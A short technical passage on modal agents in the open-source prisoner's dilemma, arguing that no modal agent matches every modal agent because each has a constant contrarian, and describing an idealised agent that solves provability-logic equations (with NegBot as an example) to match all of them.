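FairBot matches everyone in the small population made up of CooperateBot, DefectBot, PrudentBot and itself. But no modal agent matches all modal agents, because every idealised agent has a constant contrarian, and a modal agent's constant contrarian is also modal. Barasz and colleagues do not state this, but it follows from the same theorems. For any modal agent X, we can replace every statement about the opponent's actions in its formula with a single letter k, then solve the equation "k is true exactly if X's formula is false". The solution does not mention the opponent, so it defines a modal agent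 that takes the same action against everyone. Against X, this action is the opposite of X's, so the agent is X's constant contrarian.

An idealised agent outside this population can match every modal agent, just as S_D can match every opponent with a shorter time limit. Given an opponent's formula, the agent solves the equation "k is true exactly if the opponent's formula is true", where k means that the agent cooperates with the opponent. If the formula mentions simpler agents, it solves the equations for those first. The agent and its opponent then both cooperate exactly if the solution is true. Against NegBot, for example, the agent cooperates exactly if PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so NegBot cooperates too.

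A referee can compute what this agent does, but no program that always answers can replace it. If such a program returns C against NegBot, its run can be written out as a proof in PA that it cooperates, so NegBot defects. If it returns D, PA cannot prove that it cooperates, so NegBot cooperates. NegBot is therefore a contrarian for every program that always answers.
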